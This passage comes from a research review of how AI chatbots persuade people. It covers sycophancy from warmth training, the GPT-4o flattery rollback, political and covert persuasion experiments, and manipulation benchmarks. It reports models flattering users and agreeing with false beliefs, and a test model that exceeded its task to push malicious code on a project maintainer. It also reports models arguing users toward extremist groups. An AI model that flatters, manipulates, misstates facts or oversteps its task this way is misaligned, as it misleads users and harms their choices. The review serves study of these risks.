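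A chatbot can also appeal to people by adapting to what it knows about them, but researchers disagree about how much this adds to its persuasiveness. The best-known evidence that it helps comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the details, the odds were 21.3% higher than with a human debater, which was not statistically significant. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was only just significant.

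*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) cites work by Matz and colleagues in which people found tailored messages more persuasive than generic ones. In its own two experiments with donation appeals, personalised appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

However, personalisation added very little in Hackenburg's large experiments on political persuasion. Yazan and colleagues also describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every participant received personalised answers, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. The fourth included people who received non-personalised answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

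In the flood-barrier experiment, half of the participants received explanations built around their job or hobbies. This made the chatbot about seven points less persuasive when its tone was neutral, but not when its tone was warm, perhaps because personal references seem odd from an otherwise impersonal source. Similarity can also backfire when models copy how people speak. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on models that imitated their own social group's speech.

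The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* treats the two as separate outcomes. The kind of tailoring may matter too. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to a person's age or job will make little difference unless that trait is important to them, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better.

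Lin's fourth experiment and the size of Hackenburg's study make a small average effect more likely than a large one, at least for political arguments. Neither result is much evidence about an assistant that has remembered a user's worries for a year. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Warmth training and errors

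Training a model to be warm can change what it tells readers, even if a warm tone itself has little effect on them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

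| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, well above the average rise of 7.4 points for plain questions.

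The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so training on new replies alone does not explain the warm models' errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. They seem to have kept most of their knowledge while becoming less likely to contradict the user.

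Instructing models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training them to be. The models are now old, and commercial developers may use training that protects accuracy better. The tests involved no users, so they show how warmth affects answers but not whether people believe the errors. Together with Cheng's results, they suggest that warmth training makes models more agreeable, and that this agreement affects people in a way that tone alone does not.

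### The GPT-4o withdrawal

Developers can make a model flattering without intending to. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

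OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

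OpenAI's checks before the release were also partly based on what users liked. The small group who tried the update responded well, and most automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment of its mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

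Experiments on users' preferences make the explanation plausible. In Ibrahim's companionship research, 500 people talked briefly with each of three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated their satisfaction with the default version at 4.41 out of 5, and with the version told to prioritise accuracy at 3.76. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers. The default version ended up right 59.6% of the time, and the version told to prioritise accuracy 81.9%.

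People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Naveed and Fain also tested a version whose accuracy under pressure fell to 8.7%, and users liked it no better than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. The same researchers sent standard questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Training on users' approval probably favours a fairly agreeable model over a frank one, but it doesn't necessarily favour ever more flattery.

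### The case for warmth

Warmth also has value. A patient may ignore good advice from a chatbot that seems cold, or stop using it before it recommends seeing a doctor. In posts included in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users valued the chatbot's validation as an accessible form of therapy, though others complained that constant validation had made its feedback meaningless.

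None of the experiments described here tested whether warmth makes people more likely to accept sound health advice. The closest evidence is mixed. In the three-week trial, people reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice. But that advice was more self-centred, and it did not improve their emotional well-being more than the other chatbots' advice did. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a "spoonful of sugar" effect, in which flattery makes criticism easier to accept, and found no evidence of one.

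The case for warmth is stronger when warmth is separated from agreement. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or the way it disagreed. Cheng's experiment on style did separate the two, and critical replies worked about as well in a warm style as in a machine-like one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though nobody yet knows how well this would preserve both warmth and honesty. A chatbot trained this way could still praise the saver for thinking ahead, as long as it also mentioned the fee and the bad year.

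## How far models change minds in experiments and in daily life

An expert tone or ready agreement can sway people, but deciding whether to regulate persuasive models also requires knowing by how much. In recent experiments, one conversation with a model told to persuade moved political views by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In an eight-week test that was closer to everyday use, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Researchers disagree about which result better reflects how much models persuade people in daily life.

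### What the numbers mean

Studies that ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 usually report effects in points. To compare studies with different scales, researchers convert the effects to standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the average.

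Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured support for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One standard deviation was about 1.4 points on their five-point scale, so an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moved the average answer by about half a point, and an effect of 0.034 by a twentieth of a point. If 100 people with a bell-shaped spread of views stood in order of how much they support the policy, the larger effect would move someone in the middle past about 14 of the others, and the smaller effect past one.

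### Rough parity in early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero. This means that models persuaded people about as well as humans did, not that they had no effect.

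Results varied widely between the studies behind this average. The average is also based on old models, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured how effective people thought a message was, rather than whether it changed their minds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of the variation to the model, the format and the topic, and uses this to explain why newer studies find models more persuasive than people. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues supports this explanation only weakly. They warn that they had too few studies to test so many factors at once, and when they tried, the GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 models.

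### Voters in three countries

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which a chatbot argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. The US experiment had 2,306 participants.

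Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect in the United States at 2 to 3 points out of 100. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points for opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. The effect also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment about legalising psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had settled views on it. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

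The larger shifts are points on a rating scale. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes them as percentage points, which makes them sound like shares of the vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will probably still vote for Trump, and only people near the middle are likely to switch. Vargiu and Nai also mix ratings with votes when they contrast the results with political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

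Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite the instruction to be factual.

### Debaters and canvassers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, later ran a more demanding comparison of models and human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, people rated a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

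The human persuaders had strong incentives, with every group except the random recruits competing for a top prize of £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, also voted on which positions everyone would argue. The table shows how far each group moved people, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
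|---|---|---|---|
| Random recruits | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them. The debaters could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive. No individual persuader reliably beat the models' average.

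The models did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Normally, a model wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. This may also help to explain the parity in the meta-analysis, since speed is no advantage when a human author has as much time as the model to write a single message.

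The restriction reduced the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This extends the earlier finding by Hackenburg's team that information density makes models persuasive. Emphatic wording, which seemed to help Claude a little in the quiz experiment, doesn't explain the models' lead here, because they used fewer words such as "absolutely" than the human persuaders did.

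The restriction also lowered people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each out of 100, and their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by between 6 and 7. So the flow of information made the models seem more expert and, to a lesser extent, more likeable. People were poor at spotting falsehoods, since whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

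A fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

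Most of the persuasion wore off within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When people received another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

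These results come from paid participants typing to strangers. A friend, a doctor or a salesperson speaking face to face might do better against a model than a champion debater who has to type. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which stopped people from using AI-generated text but may have slowed the human persuaders.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In these experiments, researchers arranged for the persuasive conversation to take place. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot could do while people used it for their own purposes. They built a service with features such as web search and voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three conditions for eight weeks:

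- Covert persuasion: the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, at most once in each relevant conversation.
- Control: the chatbot had no such instructions.
- Open persuasion: the chatbot had no such instructions for eight weeks, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that challenged the person's view of the policy.

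The team chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. The table shows how far participants' opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
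| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a hypothetical vote for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about the policy | 54 words per relevant conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect barely passed the researchers' test for statistical significance, and the change in votes was too small to distinguish from zero. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no clear growth over time.

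The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up the policy. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention, but the policy came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

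Rarity explains only part of the small effect. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably also a weak form of persuasion. The covert instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for persuasion received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The models were capable of stronger persuasion, since in a separate experiment with open conversations about the same policy, DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82.

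Timing also exaggerates the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was presumably strongest, whereas many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099, although this comparison is not a strict causal test. If the open conversation's effect faded as the effects of Lin's conversations did, about 0.12 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is three or four times the overall covert effect rather than ten.

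The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to describe the chatbot as biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and used it just as often during the experiment, so a company that looked only at current use could miss the damage to the service. The persuasive effect of the covert instructions was larger among people who had trusted the service beforehand, as expected if trusted sources are more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

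The experiment may understate what a determined company could achieve. The researchers tested restrained instructions on one topic and did not train the models to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content. Other conditions favored the chatbot, because the topic was easy to raise and the researchers paid people to keep talking.

### The dispute over real-world influence

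Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Tadepalli also argues that models can't make anyone listen to them, even though they can win a debate. Tadepalli adds that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should already be visible, and that there is no evidence of them.

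Data on what people discuss with chatbots support this argument. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of American conversations in one week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

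The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using a model. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter a model persuaded, compared with $100 using traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than one might expect from the low price of generating text.

Others put more weight on capability and scale. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could go to whoever can afford the best models, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions the models will argue for. The one-point change in votes, if real, would amount to 10,000 votes among a million users, enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues also accept that effects of this size could matter in a close race.

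Reports of AI-assisted influence already exist. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists state-linked operatives who used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups that used it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute acknowledges that these cases don't show how effective the influence is. They suggest that looking only for changed election results could miss some of the harm, since a fraudster needs to convince only one employer.

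Some of the disagreement is about the future. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes that models probably don't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch (2026) also argues, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, that models could soon surpass the best human persuaders, and that this ability may be central to many of the earliest ways AI could take control from people. Someone could accept this forecast and still agree with the sceptics about the present.

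The sceptics have the stronger case on covert political persuasion by today's chatbots. A very large effect would be hard to overlook, and the best field experiment, by Velez and colleagues, found a tiny one. But the lack of visible effects is weak evidence against small ones. Velez and colleagues barely detected theirs with 2,566 completed surveys and a control group, and an outside observer of an election has neither. Their result is also weak evidence about what happens when a user brings up the subject and wants a full answer.

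### Persuasion that helps people

Persuasion by a model can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. Costello and colleagues (2024) built DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believe. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is a little more than the effect of the open conversation in their own study, although many people would expect conspiracy beliefs to be harder to change.

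The method doesn't guarantee a good result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether the public ends up better informed depends on how accurate a model is and what it replaces. For example, a chatbot that gets one claim in ten wrong could inform people better than a misleading leaflet but worse than a good newspaper.

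Some people resist a chatbot's arguments even when its facts are correct. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on an analysis of DebunkBot's conversations, in which resistance was especially important among the participants most invested in a theory. One told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others thought it trusted official sources too much. Seeming human can therefore make a chatbot less persuasive if people see it as a naive human.

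Wardle and colleagues also warn that such conversations could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist them, and that an average improvement would hide this effect. They want researchers to ask what people think a chatbot is, whose interests it serves and how it knows things, because the same answer can seem like expertise to one person and corporate messaging to another.

Getting people's attention is also a problem for helpful persuasion. Committed believers in a conspiracy theory have little reason to open a debunking chatbot unless a researcher pays them to. But people who want to quit smoking may welcome a persuasive assistant and would probably use it more than once.

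### Advice that people ask for

The political studies don't test what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a lump, a prescription or their savings. Four of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis concerned health, but participants read a single message, such as a case for vaccination, rather than asking for advice about their own problem. Hackenburg and colleagues say that higher-stakes outcomes, including large donations and compliance with public-health policy, remain open questions. Hölbling and colleagues raise a related risk in medicine, where an overconfident answer could anchor a doctor on the wrong diagnosis.

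Several obstacles to political persuasion are weaker when people ask a chatbot for advice. They have already chosen the subject and want to read the answer. Requests for advice are also more common. On Velez's service, 4.5% of conversations dealt with everyday money and work, compared with about 0.7% on the midterm elections. A chatbot asked about money can spend its whole answer recommending a fund, instead of mentioning it in passing.

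Models could also have less influence in daily life than in experiments. People with their own money or health at stake may check the answer, ask a relative or see a professional. Researchers in the main political experiments instructed the models to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant has no such instruction. Those experiments therefore can't show how often an ordinary assistant gives one-sided advice, or how many people follow it.

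The fading of persuasive effects over time also offers less protection here, because the saver with $20,000 can move the money the same afternoon, while a political opinion may have months to drift back before an election.

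## How persuasive harm is measured

To assess persuasive harm, researchers have to measure both propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) and efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with it). Propensity is a proxy for process harm and efficacy for outcome harm. A model can score high on one and low on the other, as when a chatbot often flatters users but rarely changes their beliefs or actions.

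A study of more than 10,000 people measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how persuasive it was. On questions of public policy, the model used these techniques over three times as often when researchers told it to, but it wasn't detectably more persuasive. The study didn't count flattery or false claims to expertise. Some other tests do, but mostly with simulated users, who may react differently from real people.

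### Counting cues and comparing odds

The study comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, calculate propensity from a model's individual responses:

Propensity = responses with at least one manipulative cue ÷ all responses

A cue is a recognisable technique, such as an appeal to fear. A response with three cues counts once, but researchers can also apply the formula to one cue at a time.

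The team measures efficacy with an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't.

Odds ratio = odds among people who talked to the model ÷ odds in the control group

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how many people moved their savings into a fund.

| Invented example | Moved the money | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people who talked to a chatbot | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
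| 200 people in the control group | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |

The odds ratio is 2, but the chatbot made people only 1.6 times as likely to move their money, because the shares who moved it were 40% and 25%.

Suppose a chatbot gives 200 people five responses each, and 150 of the 1,000 responses contain a manipulative cue. Its propensity, the share of responses that contain a cue, is 15%. If no one receives more than one of those 150 responses, 150 people receive a cue. If the 150 responses are instead concentrated in 30 conversations, only 30 people do. Propensity is 15% in both cases, so it can't show how many people received a manipulative cue.

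### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut's team ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind had already published some of the results in its safety documents for that model. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, went through one of three conditions, and gave their view again:

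- Told to manipulate: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Given only a goal: the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Control: participants turned over information cards that favoured one side.

The finance task resembles the savings example. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one, while the model argued for one of the funds. They could then stake a $1 bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus.

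The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the model's side. They counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards | Odds ratios against the cards |
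|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | 1.46 and 1.39 |
| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | 2.10 and 1.83 |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | 4.76 and 3.53 |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | 3.44 and 3.05 |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | 1.04 and 0.73 |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | 1.42 and 0.79 |

In the policy experiments, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. At the lower rate, about 37% of conversations with five responses would contain at least one cue if the cues were spread randomly. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in changed beliefs, petition signatures or donations.

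The researchers conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy. Their evidence is strongest on policy, the only subject for which they measured propensity. In finance and health, instructing the model to manipulate made it significantly more persuasive on three of the eight measures: strengthened beliefs about finance and both belief measures in health. The researchers didn't count the cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether additional manipulation explains the difference.

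Some cues may also make persuasion less effective. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, because a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

The control group makes the odds ratios hard to compare across subjects. The model strengthened beliefs in a smaller share of people in finance than in health, but its odds ratio was far higher in finance because the finance cards had so little effect. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed more because they were written as focus group reviews. An odds ratio near 1 means that the model had about as much influence as a set of one-sided cards, and that influence could be large. A second control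 group with balanced cards would show how far the model and the one-sided cards each moved people from the beliefs they would have formed from fair information.

Beliefs and actions did not always go together either. Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to commit themselves or their money in the health and policy tasks, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The comparisons between countries pooled people who read cards with people who used a chatbot, so they show how people in each country respond to such experiments, not how susceptible they are to AI.

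### The AI judge and its eight cues

Another language model counted the cues. On clear examples, this AI judge matched academic experts' labels 94.8% of the time. The team also built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On that set, the judge matched human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the raters confirmed about 70% of the cues it reported.

In a small check, the researchers measured how well experts agreed with the judge and with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Experts scored 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this to suggest that the judge is closer to expert opinion than laypeople are, but 0.15 is very low. No judge can be reliably right when people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt. The 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore rough figures,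 though the gap between them is large and the same judge produced both.

The judge looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, causing doubt about one's surroundings, causing doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The team took them from the taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues after experts identified them as the most important threats to people's ability to decide for themselves. Nearly all belong to the taxonomy's category of manipulative strategies. The judge did not count false authority or flattery, which belong to other categories.

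This leaves much authoritative and attractive persuasion unmeasured. The expert answer and the warm answer about the fund would both score zero, since neither frightens, shames or hurries the user. A model could also flatter people in every response without raising its 8.8% score.

The participants' own ratings show some of what the cues miss. In the policy experiments, they rated the model's knowledge of the topic at over 4.3 out of 5. Although the model argued for one side throughout, they rated it 3.7 for being balanced and objective when it had only a goal, and 3.5 when it had instructions to manipulate. People evidently found it expert and fairly even-handed, but the ratings don't show whether that impression changed their minds.

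### Tests with simulated users

Some persuasion is too dangerous to test on people, such as talking volunteers into joining a terrorist group. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) therefore count attempts at persuasion instead of successes. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, one model is instructed to persuade a user of a claim. A second model plays the user, who starts out doubting the claim, and a third judges whether the first model's latest message attempts to persuade. The 600 claims range from harmless facts to calls for kidnapping.

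*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS, and that even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases on the worst topics. The researchers told Google about their findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. A test that is easy to run and repeat is well suited to checking this kind of fix.

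The test is less suited to measuring manipulation. It defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, so a sound argument for a true claim counts the same as a threat. Because the model is instructed to persuade, a high score on the most harmful topics shows that it will obey a harmful request, which is a misuse risk. It doesn't show that the model would push anyone towards a fund without being asked.

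PersuSafety, another simulated test, does measure technique. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 472 unethical tasks, and tested four of the models on neutral tasks as well. In one task, the model had to sell a retirement plan by overstating its future returns. An AI judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 2. Several concern manner, such as pretending to be an expert, overwhelming someone with information or complex language, and love-bombing (smothering someone with affection).

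Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but scored highest for unethical tactics in those it accepted. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, and these differ from model to model. Still, it shows that a developer can't use a model's refusal rate to predict how it will persuade.

Models also used more of these tactics once they knew a user's weaknesses, even for neutral goals. Claude's score for guilt-tripping in neutral tasks rose from 0.70 to 1.28. But the instructions included the full list of tactics and told the model to make use of the user's vulnerabilities, so the result is weak evidence of how models behave without such instructions. Reviewers confirmed 92.6% of the judge's scores, but they could see each score as they checked it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

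Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) cover the manner of persuasion most fully in *CogManip*. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.4, through 1,000 conversations each and scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10. The strategies include false authority, flattery and agreement with a user's mistakes. In one scenario, someone near retirement who can't afford any loss has to choose between safe deposits and riskier products.

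Flattery and excessive empathy, grouped as one category, were among the most frequent strategies, averaging above 3. False authority averaged below 1, but each additional point was associated with a drop of about 0.13 in the simulated user's resistance, which the judge rated from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for flattery. If this held for people, a test that only counted how often each strategy appeared would direct attention to flattery, the less harmful of the two.

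There are good reasons to doubt this study's results. The researchers gave each tested model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. They told the model playing the user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the tested model targeted those weaknesses, so the simulated user's resistance partly reflects that instruction. They also told the judge to count even one unnecessary sentence of empathy as manipulation if the tested model had planned it. The judge's total scores correlated at only 0.46 with those of human raters, and some raters used a far wider range of scores than others.

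Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with a model in the participant's role, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of the tested model's responses when it was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people. The researchers attribute this to simulated participants behaving differently from real ones, though they could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no person would read the results.

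OpenAI's earlier tests have a similar weakness. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, one tries to get the other to say a particular word. Their clear outcomes make models easy to compare, but Kowal and colleagues object that the scenarios are narrow and artificial, and that researchers widely dispute whether language models can stand in for human minds. In a third test, ChangeMyView, one group of people writes the prompts and another rates how persuasive the answers are, but such ratings don't measure efficacy either.

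### Single replies and unprompted persuasion

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models, without a simulated user. Three of those models then checked each reply for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The table shows how often four of the six patterns appeared.

| Pattern | Share of replies |
|---|---|
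| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention: fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% |
| Anthropomorphism: suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Sycophancy: shading the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

Three of these six patterns concern an attractive manner, and none concerns false expertise. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke the patterns and tested models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method would work on newer models. The sycophancy rate is low partly because the definition excludes praise that isn't dishonest.

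In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model persuades without being told to. They removed the instruction to persuade from the Attempt to Persuade Eval and ran it on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then trained the model on about 1,000 arguments about harmless topics, leaving out any that the source had labelled deceptive, and tested it again. The table shows how often the model argued for a claim that the simulated user doubted.

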